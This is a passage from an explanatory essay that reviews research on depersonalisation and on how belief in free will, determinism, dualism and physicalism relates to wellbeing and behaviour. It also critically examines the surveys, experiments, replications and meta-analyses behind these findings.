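Brief episodes of depersonalisation or derealisation are common. Tiredness, recreational drugs or travel to a new place can bring one on, and almost half of college students report having had one. Clinicians diagnose depersonalisation-derealisation disorder when the symptoms persist, cause distress or impairment, and are not better explained by another disorder, a drug or a medical condition. *The Prevalence of Depersonalization-Derealization Disorder* (Yang, Millman and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the available studies and put the rate at around 1 per cent of the general population and about 50 per cent of people with depression. Most cases probably go unrecognised. *A case series of 223 patients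 with depersonalization-derealization syndrome* cites 2006 records from a German health insurer in which only 0.007 per cent of members had the diagnosis.

Most patients are distressed, partly because the diagnosis requires distress or impairment. Someone who often felt like an automaton but didn't mind, and whose life went on as usual, would not meet the criteria. The clinical literature therefore can't show how often the feeling itself is unpleasant.

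The causes of depersonalisation-derealisation remain uncertain. Yang and colleagues found the highest rates, between 25 and 53.8 per cent, among people who had experienced interpersonal abuse. But *Continuous and cumulative trauma, trauma appraisals, and depersonalisation-derealisation* describes the evidence on trauma as mixed. In *Childhood and contemporaneous inflammation in depersonalisation and derealisation*, Dilkes, Gillmeister and Daughters (2026) looked for a link with inflammation in a long-running study of British children. One marker of inflammation at age nine had no association with later symptoms. Higher levels of another were associated with more derealisation at age twelve but less at a later age.

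The brain normally damps down the sensations that a person's own movements produce. *Touching and being touched* proposes that when this damping fails, the person starts to attend to movements that are usually automatic. One patient said that having to think about how to reach for a mug made them feel less in control of their body. On this account, someone could come to feel like a machine without ever having considered physicalism.

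A person may also feel like an automaton in general and still recognise that she caused a particular effect, such as a sound. Ciaunica and colleagues asked 93 people without a clinical diagnosis to press a key, listen for a tone and rate their sense of agency over it. The 46 who often had depersonalisation experiences did not give significantly lower ratings overall than the 47 who rarely had them.

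A philosophical belief might still make an episode more frightening, for instance if a patient took neuroscience to confirm that nobody was really there. Or the feeling might come first and make the belief more convincing, because describing people as mechanisms would match how the patient already felt. Someone looking back years later could easily misremember which came first.

Blackmore's experience sounds similar to depersonalisation in that she often wonders what "she" is going to do next, as though watching someone else. But she cultivated this attitude deliberately and welcomed it, whereas patients do not choose theirs. Many patients also become emotionally numb and feel estranged from their bodies, while Blackmore still likes her warm fire and the prettier road home. The numbness may account for much of their distress. Mill also went about his work "mechanically" in the winter of 1826,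 and he was frightened that all feeling was dead within him. His spirits lifted when he found that he could still cry over a book, though he had not yet reconciled necessity with having any power over his own character.

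## Surveys of belief and wellbeing

People who easily stopped believing in free will or the soul, or who never thought about either, seldom write about it, but surveys can reach them. In these surveys, people who believe more strongly in free will tend to be slightly happier and more satisfied with their lives. Few of the surveys measured whether people think of themselves as mechanisms, and unhappiness may also change what people believe, so the results don't establish that this view makes people less happy.

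### The belief scales

Early researchers treated free will and determinism as opposites. A questionnaire from 1982, for example, asked people to place themselves on a line between the two. Someone who accepted both and marked the middle would get the same score as someone with no opinion.

In *The free will inventory* (2014), Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues tried to solve this problem by writing separate scales for free will, determinism and dualism. Each has five statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The other common questionnaire, Paulhus and Carey's FAD-Plus (2011), has 27 statements and includes a scale for fatalism.

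| Questionnaire | Belief | Sample statement |
|---|---|---|
| Free Will Inventory | Free will | "People always have the ability to do otherwise" |
| Free Will Inventory | Determinism | "Everything that has ever happened had to happen precisely as it did", given what came before |
| Free Will Inventory | Dualism | "The human mind is more than just a complicated biological machine" |
| FAD-Plus | Free will | "People have complete control over the decisions they make" |
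| FAD-Plus | Scientific determinism | "Your genes determine your future" |
| FAD-Plus | Fatalistic determinism | "No matter how hard you try, you can't change your destiny" |
| FAD-Plus | Unpredictability | "What happens to people is a matter of chance" |

Separate scales matter because people who reject one of these ideas do not reliably accept another. A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two scores go together. It is 1 if the scores rise together perfectly, 0 if they have no straight-line relation, and negative if one falls as the other rises. Among the 330 Americans who took the final version of the Free Will Inventory, belief in free will had no significant correlation with determinism and a correlation of 0.32 with dualism. So if people with low free will scores are unhappy, that doesn't mean determinists are too.

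The wording of the statements is another problem. Nadelhoffer and colleagues added words such as "always" and "completely" to the free will statements because almost everyone agreed with milder versions. One statement now reads "How people's lives unfold is completely up to them". A man who has lost two jobs through no fault of his own has good reason to disagree with this and to be dissatisfied with his life, whatever he believes about free will.

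Three of the seven free will statements in the FAD-Plus are about responsibility and blame, such as "Criminals are totally responsible for the bad things they do". Using data from 1,700 participants, Stinnett, Rodriguez and colleagues developed a revised version that scores belief in free will and belief in moral responsibility separately (*Distinguishing free will from moral responsibility when measuring free will beliefs*, 2024). The scientific determinism scale also differs from what philosophers mean by determinism. Ana could believe that the past and the laws of nature fixed every step of her marathon training and still deny that her genes determine her future, since her training also helps cause it.

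The Free Will Inventory has no fatalism scale because its designers could not reliably separate fatalism from determinism. In two of the four rounds of testing, people answered the fatalism and determinism statements as though they expressed one idea. A high determinism score may therefore come from someone who understands determinism or from someone who thinks effort is useless.

Neither questionnaire has a scale for physicalism. Researchers could treat people who reject dualism as physicalists, but the dualism scale includes the statement that the mind "cannot simply be reduced to the brain". A non-reductive physicalist would agree with this statement and therefore score as partly dualist.

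### Free will and life satisfaction

Li, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *The Freedom to Pursue Happiness*, found only three earlier studies of belief in free will and wellbeing, all American. Crescioni and colleagues questioned 44 adults in the first study of their 2016 article. Those who believed more strongly in free will were more satisfied with their lives (a correlation of 0.59) and reported more gratitude, meaning and self-efficacy, and less stress. The other two studies mainly addressed other questions. Stillman and colleagues (2010) found a correlation of 0.32 between belief in free will and life satisfaction among 65 employees. Bergner and Ramon (2013) found one of 0.17 among 234 students, whom they also questioned about altruism and nonreductionism.

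Li and colleagues then surveyed 1,660 pupils aged about 16 at three schools in Chengdu, China, and 639 at another school there. They used the free will scale from the FAD-Plus and a standard five-statement measure of life satisfaction. A year later, Gooding, Callan and Hughes gave 284 American adults the same satisfaction measure and a slider running from no belief in free will to absolute belief (*The Association Between Believing in Free Will and Subjective Well-Being*, 2018). The last column below shows the 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true correlations that fit each result.

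| Study | People | Correlation with life satisfaction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescioni and colleagues | 44 | 0.59 | 0.36 to 0.75 |
| Stillman and colleagues | 65 | 0.32 | 0.08 to 0.52 |
| Bergner and Ramon | 234 | 0.17 | 0.04 to 0.29 |
| Gooding and colleagues | 284 | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.36 |
| Li and colleagues, second group | 639 | 0.22 | 0.14 to 0.29 |
| Li and colleagues, first group | 1,660 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.24 |

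The correlation is about 0.2 in the larger studies. The 0.59 figure is probably too high, since small samples often produce extreme results and researchers are more likely to publish striking ones. If both scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.2 means that about 56 per cent of people with above-average belief in free will are also more satisfied than average, compared with 44 per cent of those with below-average belief. Knowing how strongly someone believes in free will therefore hardly helps to predict how satisfied they are.

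Personality accounts for part of this small link. Outgoing, conscientious teenagers tended to believe in free will and to be satisfied with their lives. After Li and colleagues controlled for five broad personality traits, belief in free will explained a further 1 per cent of the variation in life satisfaction, a further 1 per cent of the variation in positive feelings, and no further variation in negative feelings.

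The 639 pupils also read about two universes, the deterministic one with John and the French fries, and another in which earlier events do not completely cause human decisions. When asked which universe is more like ours, 93 chose the deterministic one and 546 chose the other. The 93 were somewhat less happy than the rest, scoring 0.20 standard deviations lower on life satisfaction (a gap that just missed statistical significance), 0.24 lower on positive feelings and 0.34 higher on negative feelings.

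These 93 pupils may not all have been determinists in the philosophical sense. Using a similar story, Nadelhoffer, Murray and Dykhuis found that most people misread determinism. The pupils who chose John's universe also scored only 0.28 standard deviations lower on the free will scale than the others, so many of them must have agreed with statements such as "People have complete control over the decisions they make". Some may have been compatibilists and others may have been confused. The study can't show which were which, although only the confused pupils would have had reason to think their decisions made no difference.

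### Mood from day to day

What people think they ought to say may influence how they rate their life satisfaction. Diel, van der Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Are Free Will Believers Happier?*, looked at mood instead. In their first study, 429 Germans completed the Free Will Inventory and then used an app for six days. Five times a day, at random moments between 10 a.m. and 10 p.m., the app asked whether they were feeling good or bad. Of their 9,229 answers, 7,256 were "good".

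People who believed more strongly in free will were more likely to be feeling good. This remained true after the researchers took into account belief in dualism and determinism, self-control, life satisfaction, moral identity, religious belief, politics, age, gender and education. With all of these in the model, each extra point on the seven-point free will scale multiplied the odds of a good moment by 1.15. Odds are the number of good moments for each bad one, so the result converts as follows:

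- Average odds: 7,256 ÷ 1,973 = 3.68, or 79 per cent good moments
- Odds with one more scale point: 3.68 × 1.15 = 4.23
- Share of good moments: 4.23 ÷ (1 + 4.23) = 81 per cent

Over the 30 prompts in the study, a person who scored one point higher would have less than one extra good moment. A three-point difference, which is large for opinions about free will, would raise the share of good moments from 79 to about 85 per cent. The true association might be somewhat larger. If believing in free will makes people more satisfied with their lives, and that satisfaction improves their mood, then adjusting for life satisfaction removes part of the belief's effect on mood.

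The second study used data from 952 people in England, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Poland during the 2024 European football championship. Before the matches, they answered one seven-point question about their belief in free will. Then, on the day after each of their national team's matches, they rated how happy they felt. Those with stronger belief were again happier, and this held after adjustment for life satisfaction and demographic differences. It is hard to see why asking people the day after a match would create this link, even though that is not a typical day for many fans.

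In the German data, the link seemed to weaken among the strongest believers, so perhaps very strong belief brings no extra benefit. The researchers had not planned that analysis and did not find the same pattern in the five-country data. They also ran an experiment, but they measured belief only once in each survey, so even thousands of mood reports cannot show whether a person's mood changed after their belief did.

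### Perceived control

Gooding and colleagues suspected that people who believe in free will are more satisfied because they feel more in control of their lives. They asked their 284 participants to rate statements about control, such as "I can do just about anything I really set my mind to". Belief in free will had a correlation of 0.426 with perceived control, and perceived control had a correlation of 0.510 with life satisfaction. If belief in free will were related to satisfaction only through perceived control, its correlation with satisfaction would be the product of these:

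0.426 × 0.510 = 0.217

The correlation they observed was 0.254, so perceived control accounts for nearly all of it. A regression estimates what remains when people have the same level of perceived control. Its coefficient for belief in free will, in standard deviations, is

(0.254 − 0.426 × 0.510) ÷ (1 − 0.426²) ≈ 0.045.

If two people feel equally in control but one's belief in free will is one standard deviation stronger, the model predicts that this person will be more satisfied by less than 0.05 standard deviations, which is too small to distinguish from zero in this sample. The corresponding figure for perceived control is 0.49 standard deviations. Gooding and colleagues found the same pattern for stress.

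They also asked 88 staff and students at the University of Essex to keep a diary for two weeks. On days when participants believed in free will less than usual, they felt more stressed and depressed. This link too almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for how much control and choice each person had felt that day. Unlike the other surveys, the diaries compare people with themselves, which rules out stable differences such as personality or upbringing.

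However, in the second of their earlier studies, Crescioni and colleagues found that belief in free will still predicted life satisfaction among 77 adults after the researchers accounted for locus of control, which is whether people think that what happens to them depends on themselves or on outside forces. Gooding and colleagues replied that their own measures of control and choice were closer to what people mean by free will. When they asked the 88 diarists to define free will, 69 per cent mentioned acting without constraints, 64 per cent mentioned making choices, and none mentioned exemption from physical causes. If "free will" mostly means being able to do what one wants, questions about free will and control partly measure the same thing.

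Gooding and colleagues' data fit several causal explanations of the link between belief in free will and wellbeing, although they call the link "confounded" by perceived control, which suggests that the belief has no effect of its own. Ana might stop believing in free will, conclude that she cannot influence her life, and become unhappy as a result. Losing the belief would then have lowered her wellbeing by reducing her perceived control. Or her belief might have no effect on her wellbeing, and an illness that leaves her with less control might make her both less satisfied and less willing to say that people's lives are up to them.

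Low mood could also come first. Mill's depression began before he felt oppressed by the doctrine of necessity, and someone who feels hopeless may find it easier to agree that people cannot change their destiny. Gooding and colleagues recognise that stressful events can reduce people's sense of control. Their diary study cannot show which came first, because people rated their beliefs and their stress in the same sitting. A lecturer might report both little free will and a lot of stress after a day of unwanted meetings. It would be better to measure beliefs, sense of control and wellbeing every few months to see which changes first, though a bereavement or a new job could still change all three.

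Determinists may also be less happy if they feel less in control. *How do beliefs in free will and determinism correlate with beliefs*, which reports surveys of 682 and 532 people in Türkiye and the UK, links both scientific and fatalistic determinism to a reduced sense of control. This is unsurprising for fatalists. For scientific determinists, it may reflect survey statements such as "Your genes determine your future", which imply that what a person does later makes little difference.

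Under most of these explanations, someone who stops believing in free will but still thinks effort matters should be about as satisfied as before. Convinced free will sceptics are the natural people to survey, because many of them have thought about the difference between rejecting free will and believing that effort is useless.

### Convinced sceptics

Ordinary surveys contain few free will sceptics, and a low free will score doesn't reliably identify them. A participant with a low score may doubt their willpower, or may just disagree with the word "always" in a survey item. St Quinton (2024), in *The Life of a Free Will Skeptic Is Still Meaningful and Satisfactory*, therefore gave participants a definition of a sceptic who thinks that determinism and free will cannot coexist, and asked whether they agreed with that position. He recruited 220 people through social media and forums about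 free will for the first study, and 186 through a website for paid online tasks for the second.

The third study compared 78 sceptics with two groups who had just read passages by Francis Crick, one arguing against free will and the other about consciousness. St Quinton randomly assigned the readers to a passage but recruited the sceptics separately. The table gives average scores on scales from 1 to 7.

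| Study and group | Belief in free will | Meaning in life | Life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: sceptics (105) | 1.17 | 3.95 | 3.98 |
| 1: others (115) | 4.74 | 4.34 | 4.37 |
| 2: sceptics (87) | 1.42 | 3.80 | 3.68 |
| 2: others (99) | 4.65 | 4.06 | 3.93 |
| 3: sceptics (78) | 1.09 | 4.23 | 4.02 |
| 3: read about consciousness (67) | 5.11 | 4.51 | 4.52 |
| 3: read against free will (69) | 4.39 | 3.33 | 3.24 |

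In each study, the sceptics showed no significant difference in meaning or satisfaction from people who had read nothing against free will. St Quinton concludes that disbelief in free will is not associated with either outcome among sceptics. But the sceptics scored lower in all three studies, and each study was too small to detect a modest gap reliably. If sceptics are a fifth of a standard deviation less satisfied, a study the size of the first would have only about a one-in-three chance of finding a significant difference.

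With the studies pooled and weighted by precision, the sceptics were 0.22 standard deviations less satisfied than the comparison groups (95 per cent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.39) and scored 0.17 lower on meaning in life (0.01 to 0.34). Both gaps are small, about the same size as the gap in satisfaction among the Chinese pupils. The sceptics rejected free will almost completely, so one would expect much larger gaps if believing in it were essential to a satisfying life.

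The people who had read Crick's argument against free will still believed in free will far more than the sceptics did, with an average of 4.39 against 1.09, but they were clearly less satisfied and found life less meaningful. If wellbeing simply rose and fell with belief in free will, the sceptics would have been the worst off.

St Quinton suggests that sceptics have had time to work out what their view implies. They can still hold that choices and reasoning affect what happens, as Pereboom and Caruso do. The readers had only a few minutes, and the passage told them that their choices "have already been predetermined for us and we cannot change that". This sounds a lot like fatalism, and a reader who took it that way might reasonably have been discouraged. Some readers may also have guessed what the researcher expected and rated their lives accordingly.

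Selection could explain part of the sceptics' relative contentment. Someone who finds the loss of free will unbearable may stop reading about it or return to believing in it, and is unlikely to join a forum on the subject. St Quinton's results show that people can reject free will and be nearly as satisfied as everyone else, but not that a randomly chosen person would be if they came to reject it. To find that out, researchers would have to follow people as they stop believing in free will, including those who later return to the belief.

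### Physicalism and the soul

Forstmann and Burgmer (2018), in *A free will needs a free mind*, examined how physicalism, dualism and belief in free will correlate among 364 Americans and others on a website for paid online tasks, and then among 297 more. They measured physicalism with statements such as "The mind is fundamentally physical", and dualism with statements such as "Each of us has a soul that is separate from the body". Dualists tended to believe in free will slightly more than other people, with correlations of 0.25 in the first study and 0.17 in the second. Physicalism had almost no correlation with belief in free will (−0.08 and 0.02).

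These figures make it hard to use surveys about free will as evidence about physicalism. Suppose belief in free will raises life satisfaction, with a correlation of 0.2, and physicalism affects satisfaction only by weakening that belief. Even with the larger figure, the correlation between physicalism and satisfaction would be −0.08 × 0.2, or about −0.02. A survey would need roughly 20,000 people to detect a correlation that small.

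Forstmann and Burgmer's second study also included the FAD-Plus. Physicalism correlated with belief in scientific determinism (r = 0.46), but physicalists were slightly less fatalistic than other people. Dualism correlated with fatalism (r = 0.48), perhaps because many people who believe in souls also believe in destiny. Someone who has recently become a physicalist could still fall for the lazy argument, but most physicalists do not seem to have done so.

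Physicalism might affect wellbeing in ways unrelated to free will, by weakening people's sense of purpose but giving them more reason to look after their health. Forstmann and Burgmer cite research in which dualists reported a greater sense of purpose in life, as Caruso and Flanagan would expect. They also cite findings that dualists take less care of their health, apparently because they think the state of the body matters less to the mind.

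Religion complicates any comparison between dualists and physicalists. People who believe in souls are more likely to belong to a congregation, which gives them friends, rituals and help when they are ill. *Free, connected, and meaningful* (Moynihan, Igou and van Tilburg, 2017) found that people who believe in free will also feel a stronger sense of belonging, and that this statistically accounted for their greater sense of meaning. The researchers think belief in free will helps people live with others, but a religious community could also encourage that belief and make people feel they belong.

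Diel and colleagues adjusted for religious belief among their German participants and still found a link between belief in free will and mood, so religion does not explain all of it. The effects of religion are harder to separate from those of physicalism, because giving up the soul often means giving up a religion as well. Someone who leaves a church may miss the people more than the doctrine. A fairer test would compare atheists who think the mind is physical with atheists who think it is not.

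Philosophers are a useful group to study because many of them are physicalists and they understand the question. In 2021, David Yaden and Derek Anderson published a survey of 314 professional philosophers that covered their views, personalities and wellbeing. Those with lower wellbeing and more mental illness were more likely to be hard determinists, who think determinism is true and rules out free will. Physicalism was associated with an interest in numbers. These results suggest that denying free will is more closely tied to low wellbeing than thinking the mind is physical, though unhappy philosophers may simply find hard determinism more convincing.

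In research also published in 2021, Christopher Timmermann and colleagues measured people's beliefs before and after they took psychedelic drugs. On average, participants moved away from physicalism and towards panpsychism, the view that everything has some form of mind. The shift lasted at least six months and was associated with improvements in mental health. Following the same people over time is a strength of the study, and the result could mean that physicalism had been harming their wellbeing. But an intense drug experience might change a person's metaphysics and mood separately. It might also make someone feel closer to other people, which could both make panpsychism more appealing and improve their mood.

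In the 2018 study of Tibetan monastics mentioned in connection with Parfit, Shaun Nichols and colleagues compared the monastics with lay Tibetans, lay Bhutanese, Hindus and Westerners. The monastics denied most strongly that a person has a self that continues through life, and the researchers expected them to fear death less and be more generous. Instead, they feared death more than any other group and were the least willing to give up some of their own remaining life so that a stranger could live longer.

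These monastics were not physicalists, since Tibetan Buddhists believe in rebirth, and some may have feared what would come after death. Monastic training also makes people think about death a great deal. They may instead have accepted the doctrine without feeling it, which would fit Spinoza's view that an idea changes people's emotions only after they apply it to particular events. The result still counts against the simple prediction that people who reject the self will fear death less.

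Eliminativists are almost impossible to study with surveys because they are so rare. If one person in a thousand were an eliminativist, the five-country survey by Diel and colleagues would probably have included one. Researchers would need about 200 eliminativists to reliably detect a difference in satisfaction of a fifth of a standard deviation, so at that rate they would have to question around 200,000 people. They would also have to rewrite the questionnaires. Gooding and colleagues asked people how far they "believe in free will", but a strict eliminativist denies that anyone believes anything.

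## Experiments that weaken belief in free will

Researchers can use an experiment, but not a survey, to tell whether losing belief in free will makes people unhappy or unhappiness makes people lose the belief. If they choose at random who reads an argument against free will, the readers and the comparison group should differ beforehand only by chance, so a clear gap afterwards must come from something in the procedure. The cause may not be the change in belief, though, because the argument might also bore people, upset them for another reason, or reveal what the researcher expects.

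### What participants read

In most of these experiments, participants read something that argues against free will, answer questions that test whether their beliefs changed (the manipulation check), and then do a task or fill in a questionnaire that measures the outcome. Some researchers leave the manipulation check until the end.

The usual text comes from *The Astonishing Hypothesis* (1994), Francis Crick's book about the brain. *Lost in the Crowd* (Moynihan, Igou and van Tilburg, 2018) quotes a version stating that readers' sense of identity and free will are "no more than the behavior of a vast assembly of nerve cells". The comparison group usually reads a passage about consciousness from the same book. Other researchers give participants a series of short statements and ask them to think about each one for a minute or rewrite it in their own words.

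Crick makes several claims at once in this passage. His claim about nerve cells is physicalist, and a physicalist who believes in free will could accept most of it. He also says that people are conscious of the brain's decisions but not of the computations that lead to them, which a reader could easily take to mean that her own deliberation does nothing. Finally, he attacks the religious idea of a soul. *The association between belief in free will, personal control, and life outcomes* (Gooding, 2019) cut that part from one version to keep the focus on free will. We can therefore learn more about physicalism from these experiments than from most of the surveys. But if a reader feels worse afterwards, it may be because she now doubts that she has a soul, that she has free will or that trying makes a difference.

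### Cheating and helping

The psychologists Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler began this line of research in 2008. Their participants read a passage by Crick and then did mental arithmetic on a computer. They were told that a fault would make each answer appear on the screen unless they pressed a key. People who had read the argument against free will let the answers appear more often, and the drop in their belief in free will statistically accounted for the difference. A second experiment, which used statements instead of the passage, also found more cheating. Vohs and Schooler suggested that denying free will might give people an excuse to do as they liked.

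A year later, Roy Baumeister and colleagues reported that such statements make people less helpful. *It Is Belief in Dualism, and Not Free Will, That Best Predicts Helping* (Genschow, 2023) describes the first of their experiments, in which 64 people read 15 sentences about free will, determinism or neither. They then said how likely they were to help in six situations, such as a homeless person asking for money. Those who read the determinist sentences were less willing to help than either other group. In another experiment, people who read determinist sentences behaved more aggressively.

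Some later researchers could not reproduce these results. In 2015 Embley, Johnson and Giner-Sorolla repeated the first cheating experiment and found no effect. Their participants may have found Crick hard to follow, or their questionnaire may have measured belief too crudely. *Many Labs 5*, a large replication project, tested both possibilities with 621 participants. Some did a close copy of the original experiment, and others did a revised version with an easier text and a better questionnaire. The revisions made no difference. With the two versions combined, the experimental and control groups differed by only 0.064 standard deviations in their belief in free will (95 per cent confidence interval −0.087 to 0.22) and by 0.076 in how much they cheated (−0.082 to 0.22).

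The text barely changed what people believed, so this result can't show what would happen if they stopped believing in free will. It does show that reading the text doesn't reliably make people cheat. Participants who believed less in free will were also no more likely to cheat than the others. Damien Crone and Neil Levy similarly found no link between belief in free will and moral behaviour in four studies with 921 people.

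Nadelhoffer and colleagues reported in 2020 that belief in free will was harder to change than earlier work had implied, and they found no significant effect in either of their two cheating experiments. Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) tested six different threats to free will, none of which changed how much people blamed others or how wrong they judged an action to be. Participants did judge differently depending on whether the person in a story had been able to choose. This fits the evidence that most people understand free will as the ability to make choices. They may agree with a general statement that free will is an illusion and still assume that someone who stole a wallet could have chosen not to.

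### How far beliefs move

In 2022 Oliver Genschow, Emiel Cracco and colleagues combined the results of 145 experiments in a meta-analysis. Of these, 95 were unpublished, which matters because journals are more likely to publish striking results. The table shows how arguments against free will changed several beliefs. The effect size *g* is *d* with a slight correction for small samples.

| Belief | Change (*g*) | Experiments |
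|---|---|---|
| Free will | −0.29 | 119 |
| Determinism | +0.17 | 53 |
| Dualism | −0.29 | 28 |
| Fatalism | +0.13 | 13 |
| Unpredictability | No significant change | 12 |

A change of 0.29 is small. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who has read an argument against free will believes in free will less strongly than about 61 per cent of the comparison group, where 50 per cent would mean no effect. Even this figure overstates the effect of the usual text, because many comparison groups had read arguments in favour of free will, which raised their belief and widened the gap. Against a neutral comparison group the change was only 0.18, and experiments with Crick's passage found a change of 0.17. The tiny shift in *Many Labs 5* looks less surprising beside these smaller figures.

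Combining a text with statements weakened belief more, with a change of 0.79, although the comparison group in every such experiment had read material supporting free will. Asking people to summarise or rewrite the material straight away also strengthened the effect. The change was 0.38 when researchers measured belief immediately and 0.21 when they measured it after another task, so some of the effect may fade within the hour.

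The drop in dualism is as large as the drop in belief in free will, so these experiments move people slightly towards physicalism, whether or not the researchers intend it. They also make people slightly more fatalistic. If a text like this made people less happy, the cause could be losing belief in free will, losing belief in the soul or starting to suspect that effort is useless. Only the last would involve the mistake in the lazy argument. Researchers could distinguish these causes by having one group read that people are physical systems whose deliberation affects what they do, and another group read that people are physical systems whose future will be the same whatever they decide.

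### Why the effect on behaviour disappears

Genschow, Cracco and colleagues also combined 23 experiments on antisocial behaviour, which included cheating, prejudice and refusing to help. The large experiments tended to find that arguments against free will had no effect. Across all 23, people who had encountered such arguments behaved worse by an average of 0.33 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.11 to 0.55). That average is in line with Vohs and Schooler, but it includes small experiments, which tended to find large effects.

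Selective publication can produce this pattern even if the true effect is zero. An experiment's standard error measures how far its result is likely to stray from the truth by chance. With *n* people in each of two groups, the standard error of the effect size is roughly √(2/*n*), and a result usually counts as statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 times its standard error:

- 20 people per group: standard error 0.32, so the effect must reach about 0.62
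- 300 people per group: standard error 0.08, so the effect must reach about 0.16

If journals publish mainly significant results, most of the small experiments they publish will show large effects. Small experiments that find little or no effect will mostly go unpublished, so the average published effect will be too large.

To correct for this, researchers plot each experiment's effect against its standard error and fit a line:

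effect = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × standard error

The slope, *b*₁, shows how much larger the effects are in less precise experiments. The intercept, *b*₀, is the effect the line predicts for an experiment so large that its standard error is zero, and it serves as the corrected estimate. For antisocial behaviour the slope was 3.01, so the line predicts that an experiment with 20 people per group will find an effect about 0.7 larger than one with 300. The corrected estimate was zero. A second version of the method, which replaces the standard error with its square, also gave zero. (The method can overshoot and produce a negative number, which the researchers recorded as zero.)

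This correction doesn't prove that the effect is zero. Small experiments sometimes find larger effects because they are better controlled. A researcher in a laboratory can make sure that students read the text carefully, for instance, whereas a thousand people online may skim it. The method is also unreliable when there are few experiments to plot. But a simpler comparison also suggests that the published effects are inflated. Published experiments found an average effect of 0.50 on antisocial behaviour, while unpublished ones found 0.15, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect was also no larger in experiments that changed people's beliefs, though it should have been if the beliefs were responsible.

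The team also examined the p-values of 49 significant results for a wide range of outcomes. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no true effect. When an effect is real, very low p-values should be much more common than barely significant ones. These 49 p-values were spread almost evenly, and the evidence of a real effect somewhere in the set depended on a single experiment.

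None of these analyses treats wellbeing as a separate outcome. Too few experiments had measured meaning in life or feelings of alienation for the team to pool them, so the zero effect found for antisocial behaviour can't be extended to happiness. That result is still a reason to be wary of small published experiments on happiness, because they come from the same literature and used the same methods.

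### Telling researchers what they expect

A participant who reads that free will is an illusion and then fills out a questionnaire about free will can guess what the experiment is about. If she gives the answers she thinks the researcher wants (a demand effect), her score will fall even if her belief hasn't changed. Other participants may react the opposite way. Genschow mentions a replication attempt in which suspicion about the text seemed to weaken its effect.

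Genschow, Protzko and Braem (2026) examined this problem in *Does reading an anti-free will text affect beliefs related to free will*, a registered report, which a journal accepts before the researchers know the results. In the first two experiments, people who had read a text against free will reported less belief in free will than the comparison group, both on the same day and the next day. In the second experiment, the difference was still there a week later. The third experiment made sure that participants did not connect the later questionnaire with the session in which they had read the text, and the text then had no effect over time.

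So the apparently lasting change in the first two experiments may have been a demand effect. Recognising the study may also have reminded people of the argument, which they found convincing again while they were thinking about it. Either way, reading a short text does not seem to give people a new view of themselves that lasts through the week. Ten minutes of reading Crick is also a poor test of how the physical view affects people who, like Paul and Patricia Churchland, have thought about it for most of their lives.

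### Judging and helping other people

One effect of these texts has held up in a large replication. In 2017 Genschow and two colleagues reported that weakening belief in free will changes how people explain what others do. If a driver shouts at a cyclist, for example, an observer may attribute this to the driver's aggressive character or to his situation, such as being late for a hospital appointment. People whose belief in free will had weakened relied less on character and intentions to explain others' behavior.

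Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues repeated this experiment and 25 others in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*. Social scientists had bet on which of 41 results would hold up, and the team repeated the 12 with the best odds, the 12 with the worst and two picked at random. The new version of this experiment had 2,822 participants, up from 504 in the original. FORRT's *Belief in free will affects causal attributions when judging others' behavior*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as a success, but the effect was only about 0.14 standard deviations. Across all 26 experiments, 14 results held up, and the effects averaged less than half their original size.

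This replication shows that arguments against free will can affect more than people's stated beliefs about it. It gives modest support to Pereboom and Caruso's hope that scepticism will reduce anger, since people often get less angry with a driver once they blame his situation. But participants in these experiments explained strangers' behaviour and did not have to forgive anyone. The results also don't show whether participants became easier on themselves.

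Belief in a soul may matter more for helping than belief in free will. Genschow ran five studies with 1,467 participants, without trying to change anyone's beliefs. People who believed more strongly in dualism were more helpful (a correlation of 0.26), and the link with belief in free will was weaker (0.14). In one study, participants said how many hours they would give to help a student who was caring for her siblings after their parents died. In another, they reported how often they had done things like pushing a stranger's car. Genschow suggests that people who believe in an immortal soul may help partly because they think it is good for their soul.

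The correlations varied widely between studies. Dualism had almost no correlation with helping in the fourth study (0.04) but a very strong one in the fifth (0.58). Belief in determinism had an even stronger correlation with helping in the fifth study (0.61), although it is supposed to make people less helpful. In the last three studies, which used paid online workers, people who agreed with statements about free will also tended to agree with statements about determinism, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.60, compared with 0.13 and 0.16 in the first two studies. Some of the online workers may have given high ratings to everything, including how often they had helped strangers. These studies are weak evidence that physicalists are slightly less helpful than dualists, and they can't show that a person who stops believing in the soul will become less kind.

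### Meaning and the true self

Crescioni and colleagues, whose surveys linked belief in free will to life satisfaction, also ran two experiments. In one, participants found life less meaningful after the researchers weakened their belief in free will. In the other, participants set themselves more meaningful goals after the researchers strengthened that belief. The second result concerns what people plan to do and not only how they describe their lives, although people may soon abandon the goals they report in a questionnaire.

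Moynihan and colleagues tested 85 people online with Crick's passage. Those who read the argument against free will reported a greater sense of meaninglessness than the comparison group. However, the researchers had added a line to the comparison passage saying that people are mostly the product of their decisions and free will, so the difference could come partly from that passage encouraging its readers.

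The wording of the questions is a bigger problem. The researchers measured meaninglessness by asking participants how far the text had made them "feel a sense of meaninglessness". The average across both groups was 2.95 on a scale from 1 to 7, so most people did not feel this strongly. Someone might also answer 5 because the text seemed bleak, without finding her own life any less meaningful. The manipulation check had a similar weakness. It asked how much the text cast doubt on the belief that one has free will, and a reader can recognise that it does so without doubting the belief herself.

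A rough calculation shows how large such effects ought to be. In the surveys, belief in free will had a correlation of about 0.2 with life satisfaction. Suppose the whole of this link is causal, so that lowering belief by one standard deviation lowers satisfaction by 0.2. The average experiment in the meta-analysis lowered belief by 0.29, which should reduce satisfaction by

0.29 × 0.2 ≈ 0.06 standard deviations.

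Researchers would need about 4,700 people in each group to detect an effect of that size reliably. With Crick's passage alone, the expected effect would be nearer 0.03. An experiment with 85 people could have detected an effect this small only by luck, so if Moynihan and colleagues found a real effect, it probably had another cause. The passage may have upset people by denying the soul, or the effect may have been brief and specific to the text.

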